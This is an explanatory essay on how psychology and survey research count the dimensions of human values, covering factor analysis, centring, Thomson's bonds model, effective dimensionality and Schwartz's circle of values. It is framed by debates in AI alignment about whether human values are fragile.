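# How many dimensions do human values have? Evidence from psychology and survey research

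## What it means to count the dimensions of human values

Psychologists define a value as a goal or standard, such as security, fairness or pleasure, that a person treats as important across many situations. They measure values mostly by questionnaire. People rate how much each value matters to them, and researchers look for ratings that rise and fall together from one person to the next. The resulting summaries are short. The most widely cited model is that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) describes it as 57 values sorted into ten types, which form four broader groups at the ends of two axes. Moral foundations theory, a model of what people count as right and wrong, has five or six factors. The World Values Survey, which polls people around the world, yields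 a chart that places whole countries on two axes.

Some writers on artificial intelligence see human values very differently. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human value has many parts and that losing a single one could ruin the future. His main example is boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagined a mind that has almost every part of human value but lacks this one, and so could find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

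The essay gives two more examples of the same form. A mind that cares about pleasant feelings, but not about what they refer to, would enjoy the sensation of discovery and friendship without discovering anything or helping anyone. A mind that cares about everything except subjective experience would keep making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this is possible.

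Yudkowsky claimed only that there is "more than one dimension of human value" whose loss would be fatal. He allowed that other losses would not be, and he gave no total, so a reader could accept the boredom example and still believe that values have six dimensions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised two further doubts in a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Following the AI researcher Katja Grace, he observed that deleting boredom altogether is a rather particular way of getting values slightly wrong. He also pointed out that some people, including friends of his, endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss or of life inside an experience machine. The closest thing he had seen to a general argument for fragility was that two goals that agree in familiar cases may diverge once a powerful optimiser searches a far wider range of cases, though he did not think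 this argument airtight.

The number of dimensions matters here because the chances of meeting independent requirements multiply. Suppose someone picks a goal for a powerful AI system at random. The goal must fall within tolerance on every dimension, and has an independent 50% chance of doing so on each. About 3% of goals pass if there are five dimensions, and fewer than one in a quadrillion pass if there are fifty. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) contains a graded version, in which the value of a future is the product of *N* independent scores, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The expected value is 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, which is again about 0.03 for five scores.

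A short list of dimensions would therefore be good news, and some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems acceptable goals, have hoped for one. The LessWrong forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, for instance, argues that whether a machine can learn human values at all depends on those values having few dimensions. But the *k* in the calculation is the number of requirements on a goal, which is not what survey researchers have counted.

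### Three counts that share a word

Different ways of counting the dimensions of human values can give very different numbers. In a hypothetical town, everyone wants clean water, safe streets and working schools, and the residents disagree only about taxes. A survey researcher would find one dimension of variation, or *factor*, among them. A resident judging the council's new plan may weigh a dozen *considerations*, including water and streets. A machine that ran the town would have to meet every *constraint*, meaning every requirement it could not violate without the residents finding its conduct unacceptable. Clean water is a constraint, but it contributes nothing to the researcher's factor because all the residents answered that question the same way.

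Factors can also fail to match considerations where people do differ in their values. Across a population, people who give high priority to personal achievement tend to give lower priority to benevolence, so the two values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's model. But general practitioners, whom Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues mention, presumably need both to do their job well. Two values that form opposite ends of one axis in the population are therefore separate considerations in a doctor's decisions.

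Most of the evidence on the dimensions of human values is about the number of factors. Choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes, come closer to counting considerations. We need a further argument to infer the number of constraints from either count, and we need to know what a factor is to judge that argument.

### From answers to factors

Suppose 1,000 people rate the importance of four things from 1 to 6: helping others, treating people fairly, being rich and having power. For each pair of items the researcher computes a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when people who rate one item above its average tend to rate the other above its average too. The invented results are these:

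| | Helping | Fairness | Wealth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helping** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Fairness** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Wealth** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Power** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The correlation table leaves out the average ratings. If every respondent had rated helping one point higher, the table would be the same. This matters particularly for values. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on 82 countries, describes large differences in priorities between individuals but a similar average ranking of the values in most groups. The table preserves the individual differences but not this shared ranking.

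The researcher's software next finds the weighted sum of the four ratings that differs most between people, as measured by its variance. It then finds the sum with the largest variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues in this way until there are as many sums as items. In each sum, the squared weights must add up to 1. The variances of these sums are the eigenvalues of the matrix. For this table they are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 4 because each of the four items, once standardised, has a variance of 1.

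The largest eigenvalue belongs to the sum of all four ratings, which separates people who rate everything high from people who rate everything low. The second largest belongs to a contrast, helping and fairness minus wealth and power. *Explained variance* is an eigenvalue's share of the total, which is 45% for the sum and 35% for the contrast, or 80% together. The other 20% includes every difference between people who rate helping above fairness and people who do the reverse, so a two-dimensional summary treats those people as alike.

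So far this is principal component analysis, which only re-describes the data. Factor analysis proper adds a causal model, and applied researchers often confuse the two, as van der Eijk and Rose (2015) complain in *Risky Business*. The model says that unobserved variables produce the answers. With two factors, a person's answer to item *i* is

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *λ<sub>i1</sub>F<sub>1</sub>* + *λ<sub>i2</sub>F<sub>2</sub>* + *e<sub>i</sub>*

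where the *F*s are the person's positions on the factors, the *λ*s (loadings) give the strength with which each factor drives the item, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is whatever is peculiar to that item, including error. In the example, let one factor drive helping and fairness and the other drive wealth and power, each with a loading of 0.77, and let the two factors correlate at 0.17. The model then reproduces the whole table: 0.77 × 0.77 is 0.6, and multiplying that by 0.17 gives 0.1. These factors account for 60% of the variance, where the two components accounted for 80%, since the model assigns 40% of each item to *e<sub>i</sub>*. A percentage of explained variance means little until one knows which method produced it.

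Researchers can choose where to draw the axes. If they plot the items as points on a sheet of paper, helping and fairness form one cluster, and wealth and power form another. They can draw the first axis between the two clusters and read it as the general importance of values, with a second axis at right angles that contrasts others with self. Helping then has loadings of 0.59 and 0.50, and wealth has 0.59 and −0.50. If they turn both axes by 45 degrees, each axis passes near a cluster. Helping now has loadings of 0.77 and 0.06, and the factors look like "care for others" and "personal advancement". Turning the axes is called *rotation*, and it changes what researchers call the factors but not the number of factors or their fit to the data.

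If the researcher also lets the axes tilt away from a right angle, the stray 0.06 disappears and the factors become correlated, as in the solution with 0.17 above. Psychologists often allow this because most of the traits they study are related. When there are several correlated factors, they can analyse those correlations in the same way to obtain higher-order factors. Schwartz developed his model differently, but it has the same layered form, and it could reasonably be said to have 57, ten, four or two dimensions.

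### How many factors to keep

In an exploratory analysis, the researcher has no fixed number of factors in mind and needs a rule for how many to keep. The oldest common rule, Kaiser's, is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue of at least 1, which means it accounts for at least as much variance as a single item. In a scree test, the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors that come before the curve flattens.

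*Parallel analysis* accounts for sampling error, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even in pure noise. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (2021) describes the procedure. Researchers generate many random data sets with the same numbers of people and items, compute their eigenvalues, and keep a factor only while its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or the 95th percentile, of its random counterparts. In the four-item example, all three rules give two dimensions. The participation ratio, which combines all the eigenvalues instead of applying a cutoff, gives 2.9.

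In a confirmatory analysis, by contrast, the researcher states in advance how many factors there are and which items belong to each, then tests whether the correlations this model implies match the observed ones. The two-factor model above matches them perfectly. A one-factor model cannot match them, because if a single factor drove all four items, the correlation of helping with fairness multiplied by that of wealth with power would have to equal the correlation of helping with wealth multiplied by that of fairness with power. The first product is 0.36 and the second is 0.01.

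Dimensions are harder to count in real questionnaires, and van der Eijk and Rose used simulations to measure how often the usual procedures find too many. They simulated 2,400 data sets of five, eight or ten agree–disagree items, in which the answers always reflected exactly one underlying dimension plus random error. With ten items, a normally distributed population and ordinary correlations, Kaiser's rule found too many factors in 55% of data sets and parallel analysis did so in 36%. Confirmatory tests did worse. With ten items, three standard measures of fit each rejected the correct one-factor model at least 96% of the time, however the population was distributed.

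The answer scale causes this problem. Nearly everyone agrees that one should help a friend in danger, but hardly anyone agrees that one should give away half of one's income. Although both items may reflect the same generosity, the answers cluster at opposite ends of the scale, which shrinks the correlation between them. Van der Eijk and Rose cite a case in which a true correlation of 0.75 appeared as 0.25 in answers on a five-point scale. Items that most people agree with then correlate more strongly with each other than with items that few people agree with, and the analysis returns a separate factor for each group. Polychoric correlations, which estimate the underlying correlation from the coarse answers, reduced the two figures for ten items to 6% and 5%, but hardly helped with the confirmatory tests.

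The correct number of factors in these simulations was one, so they could only show over-counting. An automated form of the scree test never over-counted in them, though other studies have found that it tends to miss real factors. For values research, the simulations imply that a count of five or six factors from rating scales may overstate the number of ways people differ.

On real data, the rules can disagree widely. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) applied them to measurements of software. Parallel analysis gave 22 factors, Kaiser's rule gave eight, the scree plot gave two or eight, and theory gave five. The researchers dismissed 22 as unreasonable and started from eight, which explained 71% of the variance. *semanticfa* (2026) presents a program that analyses the wording of questionnaire items instead of people's answers. For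 an inventory designed to cover five domains, parallel analysis gave five factors, Kaiser's rule gave six, and a criterion based on entropy gave two.

Many textbooks advise researchers to fall back on whether the factors make sense. Van der Eijk and Rose distrust this advice because researchers can make sense of almost anything. They point to a demonstration in which factors from random, unrelated variables fitted easily into the existing literature. Statisticians have not agreed on a replacement. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?* (2025), a review, calls choosing the number of factors decisive and very difficult. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026), which compares 15 methods, still treats it as an open challenge, especially for large models.

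### Maps of values

Much of the research on values uses multidimensional scaling instead. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions, usually two, and software places the items on a map so that items people answer similarly are close together. Stress measures how badly the distances on the map misrepresent the data, with zero meaning a perfect fit. The usual version of multidimensional scaling fits only the order of the distances.

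This can change the count. The four invented items fit on a single line, with helping and fairness at one end and wealth and power at the other, because this arrangement makes every distance within a pair shorter than every distance between pairs. Factor analysis needed two factors for the same table. The missing factor is the overall level, the tendency to rate everything high or low. Borg and Bardi (2016) explain in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that scaling fits the distances between items and ignores the angles between them, so what all the items have in common does not appear on the map.

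Low Stress means that a map has enough dimensions, but it does not confirm any particular arrangement of the points. Maps can also be based on judgments of similarity in meaning instead of ratings of importance. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues asked 109 psychology students to judge how similar 16 of Schwartz's values were to one another, using all 120 possible pairs. A two-dimensional map fitted well, with a Stress of 0.14 against a recommended maximum of 0.24, and across seven studies of this kind the maps broadly resembled Schwartz's. People's understanding of what value words mean therefore has roughly the same layout as their differences in priorities. The two are still distinct, since an earlier study that these researchers cite found only a modest correlation (−0.26) between how similar in meaning people judged two values to be and how far apart they rated them in importance.

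### Centring

Researchers who study values usually first remove the overall level by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings, a step called *centring* or ipsatising. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends this in its documentation of a 21-item values questionnaire, to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Schwartz, quoted by Borg and Bardi, argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others.

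If the four invented items have equal spread, centring removes the first component. The correlation between helping and fairness falls from 0.6 to 0.27, and the correlation between helping and power from 0.1 to −0.64. People who care more about helping also care very slightly more about power in the raw answers, but the two look like opposites after centring. Some of this is arithmetic, because a person's centred ratings must sum to zero. With four items of equal spread, this forces the correlations between different items to average −1/3, whatever people believe. With ten values, the forced average is −1/9. When a study of centred scores describes two values as conflicting, it means that people who rank one high tend to rank the other low, though they may care a good deal about both.

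Borg and Bardi examined the discarded average. In six samples, from 69 British students to 54,673 residents of 29 European countries, the first principal component of the ten Schwartz values explained between 27% and 46% of the variance and correlated at 0.978 or higher with people's mean ratings. When they mapped people and values together using the 69 students' raw ratings, the circle of values appeared in three dimensions but not in two. It formed an almost flat disc, and the third dimension corresponded closely to people's mean ratings. Schwartz's model has two dimensions partly because researchers have left out the third.

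Whether they should is disputed. Many attribute the mean to a habit of ticking high numbers. Borg and Bardi suggest that it partly reflects how strongly values guide a person's life in general. In the European sample, the mean correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Those outcomes were also self-ratings, so a habit of giving favourable answers might produce the same correlations. The mean correlated at only 0.07 with a more concrete outcome, how often people attend religious services.

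### Comparing groups

All of this assumes *measurement invariance*, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test this in steps. The weakest requirement is that the same items belong to the same factors in each group. A stronger one is that the loadings are equal. The strongest is that people with the same position on a factor give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Comparing group averages requires this strongest form.

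People in one country may read the item about power as bossing others about, while people in another read it as taking responsibility for a family. The item would then go with wealth in the first country and with helping in the second. A researcher might find two factors in both countries and report that the structure of values is the same, though the factors would differ. The way people use the scale can also affect which factors appear, even within a single society. Borg and Bardi describe research on the "Big Five" personality traits among people with little formal education, whose raw ratings did not show the expected five factors but showed them clearly after centring.

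## Why a few factors can come from many causes

A factor that appears in every country and under every rule for counting factors may not correspond to any single thing in people's minds. Factor analysis works from correlations, and very different sets of causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists know this mainly from a long debate about intelligence.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman, who invented factor analysis, attributed this to a general factor of intelligence, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test. From 1914 on, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general factor.

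### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small causes, which he called "bonds", and that each test draws on a random sample of them. He never settled what a bond was, but it could be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. For a questionnaire about values, the equivalents might be a childhood spent in poverty, a habit of prayer or a recent burglary.

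Suppose there are 1,000 such causes, all independent and equally strong, and each item draws on a random half of them. A person's answer to an item is the sum of its 500 causes. Any two items share about 250 causes, because about half of the first item's causes also affect the second. Their correlation is the number of shared causes divided by the number each item draws on, 250/500, or 0.5. In general, items that draw on proportions *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the causes have an expected correlation of √(*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) (Tredoux, 2025, *A gaggle of g's*). An item that draws on 80% of the causes and one that draws on 20% would correlate at 0.4.

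Now take ten items that each depend on half of the 1,000 causes. Every correlation between them is about 0.5. The sum of all ten items has an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the other nine eigenvalues are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. Kaiser's rule, the scree test and parallel analysis would all indicate one dimension, accounting for 55% of the variance, even though 1,000 equally strong causes produced the answers.

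A confirmatory test would not reveal the mistake. For four items, a one-factor model requires that *r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>34</sub> = *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>24</sub>, where *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between items 1 and 2. In Thomson's model, both products have the expected value √(*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>4</sub>), whatever the four proportions are.

The factor also carries very little information about the individual causes. In this example, the factor is effectively the sum of all 1,000 causes, so its correlation with each one is only about 0.03. Knowing people's exact positions on the factor would therefore explain only 0.1% of the variance in any one cause.

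The statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated a less regular version in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), giving 11 imaginary tests to 1,000 imaginary people. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to all 11. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model. The average over 1,000 repetitions with fresh random draws was lower, at 29%. Borg and Bardi found similar shares for the first component of people's raw ratings of values.

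The argument extends to several factors. If ten groups of items each draw on a separate pool of 1,000 causes, an analyst will find ten factors even though there are 10,000 causes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* credits the statistician David Bartholomew and his colleagues with a version of Thomson's model that allows more than one factor.

In its simplest form, though, the model produces only positive correlations. Values research also finds oppositions, such as the one between helping others and having power. Reproducing those would require centring the ratings or adding causes that raise one rating while lowering another.

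### What defenders of common factors reply

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the model and showed that statistics cannot distinguish it from Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) then showed how to fit it to test scores. Thomson's model gives each person a single score, much as Spearman's does, but the score measures how much capacity the brain can apply to a test rather than a separate ability.

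If a single common cause drives ten items, a change in that cause moves all ten, whereas in Thomson's model a change in one cause moves about five, each by an amount too small to notice. Researchers cannot distinguish the two models by surveying people only once.

Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, thinks Thomson assumed the general ability (*g*) he claimed to do without. Each bond must be able to contribute to any test, so Tredoux sees each one as a small piece of *g*. Tredoux also rejects Thomson's claim that chance produces the correlations, because they depend on the proportions *p*, and the square root of each proportion behaves exactly like a factor loading.

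This seems right about algebra and may also be right about intelligence, but it does not reduce the number of causes. If *g* consists of 1,000 independent pieces, each can still change while the others stay the same.

Other defenders rely on evidence from outside the correlation table. The psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen pointed out that a simple task should use few bonds and therefore correlate weakly with other tests, yet some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the rest. Eysenck (1987) also thought the theory unlikely given experiments on reaction times. Jensen also complained that the theory is too vague to refute directly. Shalizi concedes that real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that his simulated tests passed, so the simple version of the theory produces data that fit a single factor better than real data do.

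Under Thomson's model, different test batteries can yield the same general factor. Wendy Johnson and colleagues studied people who took three different batteries, 42 tests in all, and found that the general factors were statistically indistinguishable. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post replying to Shalizi, takes this as evidence against the model, on the grounds that different tests would sample different abilities and so yield different factors. But suppose, as in the simple model, that each item in two ten-item batteries draws on a random half of the same 1,000 causes. Every correlation among the 20 items is then about 0.5, between batteries as well as within them, and an analyst would find one factor common to both.

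A small number of factors in people's values could therefore come from a few causes or from thousands. To find out which, researchers would need experiments or detailed studies of how people reach their answers.

### An effective number of dimensions

A factor count throws away the small eigenvalues. The *participation ratio* keeps them all. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

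PR = (Σ*λ*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ*λ*<sup>2</sup>

If *n* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is *n*. If one of those *n* shrinks, the ratio falls to between *n* − 1 and *n*. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) therefore describes the ratio as a "softer" relative of a matrix's rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue in full, however small.

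For the ten items above, the sum of the eigenvalues is 10 and the sum of their squares is 5.5<sup>2</sup> + 9 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 32.5, so the participation ratio is 10<sup>2</sup>/32.5, or about 3.1. These items have one factor and about 3.1 effective dimensions, but 1,000 causes. The ratio can never exceed the number of items, so here it could not be more than 10 however many causes there were.

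Suppose a questionnaire has 40 items. The first two eigenvalues are 8 and 4, and the other 38 share the remaining 28 equally, at about 0.74 each. Most analysts would report two factors, which explain 30% of the variance. The squared eigenvalues sum to 64 + 16 + 20.6 = 100.6, so the participation ratio is 1,600/100.6, or about 16. It is much higher than two because the 38 small eigenvalues, each too small to count as a factor, together account for 70% of the variance.

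These answers are compatible because they address different questions. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for personality researchers, distinguishes the two. Factor counts try to find how few variables can describe the important features of the data. The participation ratio and similar indices measure how many uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance would give the same overall amount of correlation, so a result of sixteen effective dimensions does not mean that there are sixteen factors to name.

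Real attitudes can also give a high participation ratio. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used 15 questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects such as immigration, climate change, religion and trust. Among 12,442 people who answered all of them, the ratio was 9.67. For *K* items, the ratio equals *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*<sup>2</sup>), where *r*<sup>2</sup> is the average squared correlation between items. If Suchecki and Florès computed it from correlations, a typical pair of questions correlated at about 0.2, so Europeans' opinions on one of these subjects are a poor guide to their opinions on another.

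### Error and small dimensions

Some of those effective dimensions reflect only measurement error. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer differently in a bad mood. These errors are mostly unrelated from one item to the next, so they weaken the correlations and raise the participation ratio. Del Giudice warns that the index does not separate signal from noise.

Random error can greatly increase the participation ratio. If it accounts for 30% of the variance of each of the 40 items, the true correlations are the observed ones divided by 0.7. After correction, the two large eigenvalues are 11 and 5.3, the other 38 are about 0.62 each, and the participation ratio falls from 16 to 9.8. If the 38 small eigenvalues came entirely from error, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. Random error would then have to account for 74% of the variance of each item, which is a lot even for a single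 survey question, but we can't rule it out from the eigenvalues alone.

Replication can distinguish real dimensions from patterns that arise because some items correlate by chance, especially in small samples. Researchers can split the respondents at random into two halves, find the dimensions in the first half, and then measure how much the second half varies along them. A real dimension will keep most of its variance, even if it is small, while a chance pattern will mostly vanish.

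Splitting the respondents does not remove careless answers, because both halves include careless people. To separate out careless answers, researchers have to split the measurements instead, by asking the same people twice or by writing two equivalent sets of questions. The idea is as old as factor analysis. Del Giudice (2024) quotes Spearman's advice to make "two or more independent series of observations" of each variable in *Disattenuation magic*.

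The researcher then computes how each answer on the first occasion varies with each answer on the second. Random slips on the two occasions are unrelated, so they drop out. In the 40-item example with 30% error, the 38 small eigenvalues would fall from 0.74 to 0.44. If they came only from error, they would fall to about zero. But this method treats a real change of mind as error and a misreading that people repeat as a real opinion.

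### The choice of items

Every one of these figures also depends on what the researcher asked. Suppose a questionnaire has ten uncorrelated items, one of which is about recycling, so there are no common factors. The researcher then replaces the recycling item with four rewordings of it that correlate at 0.7 with each other. One eigenvalue rises to 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, and the 13 items now have a factor that explains 24% of the variance, although the respondents are the same. The same edit lowers the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions, from 10 to 9.

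Of the 15 European questions, for example, three ask whether other people are trustworthy, fair or helpful, and only one asks how religious the respondent is. Because a factor describes what several questions have in common, trust could easily emerge as a factor of its own, but religion could not, however deeply it divides Europeans.

Researchers also edit questionnaires after seeing the results. Shalizi generated a random table of positive correlations among five tests, in which one factor accounted for 56% of the variance. When Shalizi dropped a test that fitted poorly, as a test developer might, the share rose to 68%. Developers who then judge new tests by their correlation with the old ones will strengthen the factor further.

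But the selection of questions can't explain everything. Johnson's three batteries came from different developers, and nobody had chosen the tests to agree across batteries, yet all 861 correlations among the 42 tests were positive. A factor that persists when independent teams write the questions is better evidence about people than one that depends on a particular list.

But even independent teams may all leave out the same topic. A factor analysis of the 15 European questions could not detect boredom, Yudkowsky's example, because none of the questions is about it. Even if one were, the analysis would miss boredom if everyone gave the same answer, as with clean water in the hypothetical town.

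### Differences between people and structure within a person

Most factor studies question many people once, so their factors describe how people differ from each other. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that finding such factors does not show that they are parts of each person's mind.

They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test and continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps remembers the Fibonacci sequence, and writes 13. This account involves perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. General intelligence explains why Einstein scores higher than someone else, not how he found the answer. Likewise, someone deciding whether to report a friend's theft may think about the friend, the victim and the law without ever thinking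 about a factor called "care for others".

A relationship can even have one direction across people and the opposite direction within one person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) use typing as an example in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. Faster typists make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

The number of dimensions found in a group can also differ from the number in its individual members. Borsboom and colleagues describe work in which Peter Molenaar and his co-workers gave each simulated person a separate structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When Molenaar's team analysed the whole group at a single point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

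According to Molenaar, group results carry over to the individual only if the process is *ergodic*. This requires that the same process governs everyone and that its statistical properties do not change over time. Molenaar and Campbell say in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions. Values are an awkward case because they are supposed to be stable. A person whose priorities never changed would have no dimensions of variation over time, but could still differ from other people on several.

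The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a factor is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind models that treat factors as causes are. If Weinberger is right, calling a factor a cause makes a claim about individuals that a survey questioning each person once does not test.

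Researchers can still learn something about individuals by comparing people. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that scientists discovered that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers. On their view, researchers can use a pattern across people to rule out theories that could not have produced it, even though the pattern does not reveal the structure of any one mind. Finding that structure requires repeated measurements of the same person. *Toward a Psychology of Individuals* (Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen, 2025) offers an index of whether a structure found across a population is likely to hold for its individual members. Other psychologists have looked for Schwartz's circle of values within individual people.

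## Schwartz's circle of basic values in individual questionnaires

### From a list to a circle

The best-known measure of values before Schwartz's came from the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who asked people to rank 18 goals in life, such as freedom and equality, and then 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient. In 1973, after analysing the answers, he concluded that these 36 values probably could not be reduced to a smaller number of factors. WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Rokeach Value Survey* mentions later attempts in 1975 and 1995 and says that none had consistent success. Factors are found by looking for values that correlate, and Rokeach had made this difficult by choosing, from a much longer list, values that differed in meaning and correlated as little as possible.

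Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky applied multidimensional scaling to the same 36 values and got a very different result. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018), the values fell into seven or eight types, which could be arranged in a circle on a two-dimensional map.

Schwartz published a theory of this circle in 1992. People everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups alive, and values are the goals they pursue to do so. A single action can serve some of these goals at the expense of others. Defying authority, for instance, expresses self-direction and may also be exciting, but it goes against conformity. Schwartz placed values next to each other on the circle if people can easily pursue them together, and opposite each other if they tend to conflict.

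The table lists the values in their original order around the circle, so the values in the last and first rows are next to each other on the circle. The right-hand column gives a finer division from 2012.

| Broad group | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
| | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Openness or self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
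| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
| Self-enhancement or conservation | | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| | Tradition | Tradition |
| | Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting others |
| Conservation or self-transcendence | | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
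| | Universalism | Protecting nature; concern for equality and justice; tolerance |

Schwartz had expected an eleventh value, spirituality, but it did not emerge as a separate value across the samples. The remaining ten had no special status in the theory. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" (quoted in Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*). Later papers compare the circle to the colour wheel, which people can divide into as many named colours as they find useful.

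### How the count depends on the questionnaire

Researchers have been able to tell more values apart when they asked more questions. The European Social Survey asks only 21 questions about values, roughly two for each of Schwartz's ten. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report that when researchers fitted a model with ten factors, some neighbouring values had estimated correlations close to or above 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate that high usually means that the model has separate factors for values that the answers do not distinguish. One solution was to merge such pairs, which left seven values, according to Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

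A 40-item version of the questionnaire gave a higher count. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012) reports that a confirmatory factor analysis of answers from 10,439 people in Poland distinguished 15 values. For example, security split into national and personal security, and humility separated from tradition.

Schwartz and colleagues then looked for the finest division that made sense. They searched for clusters in 344 existing maps from 83 countries, settled on 19 values, and wrote three new items for each. Each of the 57 items describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and respondents say how similar that person is to them. The researchers collected answers from 6,059 people in ten countries, most of them university students.

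Their model had 19 correlated factors, plus one more to account for the tendency to rate everything high. They judged it mainly by two measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all items are unrelated. It should be at least 0.90, and 1 is perfect. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit and should be at most 0.06. Among people who answered on a six-point scale, the first version of the model had a CFI of 0.869, which was too low. The researchers then dropped nine items and moved one to a different value, which raised the CFI to 0.915, with an RMSEA of 0.040. Among people who answered on an 11-point scale, the revised model had a CFI of 0.892, just below the threshold.

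The 19 factors were only weakly correlated. In the six-point data, their 171 correlations averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and none was above 0.80. This mean and standard deviation imply a participation ratio of about 7.5. In the 11-point data, the ratio is about 6.5. Even after the model accounts for random error and general enthusiasm about values, people's answers vary along far more than two effective dimensions.

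Nineteen is not a natural limit either. A factor needs at least two items, and preferably three, so 57 items could hardly have produced many more than 19 factors. In the Polish analysis, achievement had also split into ambition and showing success, but the list of 19 treats it as one value. Schwartz and colleagues noticed that items about health did not belong with either kind of security. They suggested that health might be another value, whose meaning varies between cultures, but did not add it to the list.

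### Why a flat map has room for nineteen values

The 48 items retained in the 2012 study also fit on a two-dimensional map, with a Stress of 0.19. The researchers could divide this map into 18 regions, 17 for single values and one shared by humility and not upsetting others. In the 15 separate samples, an average of 17.8 of the 19 values had their own region, though the researchers drew the borders by hand and allowed them to bend.

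Two dimensions are compatible with 19 values, just as a flat map of a country can show hundreds of towns. The two coordinates show where a value lies in relation to other values, but they do not measure how much a particular person cares about each one, which may take many more numbers to describe.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 19 values are spaced evenly round a circle, and two factors account for 30% of the variance in each value, with the other 70% unique to it. Any two values then correlate at 0.3 times the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours correlate at 0.28, values a quarter of the circle apart at about zero, and values on opposite sides at about −0.3. Because the correlation falls steadily with distance round the circle, multidimensional scaling would draw a perfect circle with zero Stress. But the first two principal components explain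 only 37% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 10.8. Describing people by their positions on the two axes would therefore miss most of the differences between them.

A good map therefore shows that the pattern of correlations is simple, but not how strong the correlations are or how much would be lost by ignoring everything except its two axes. As with intelligence tests, each axis could also result from many separate causes.

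### Whether the narrower values are real

Items can also form a separate factor because they repeat nearly the same question, as with the reworded questions about recycling. For example, three of the items on control of resources are about being wealthy, having the power that money can bring, and owning expensive things. A better test than separate factors is whether the narrower values relate differently to things outside the questionnaire.

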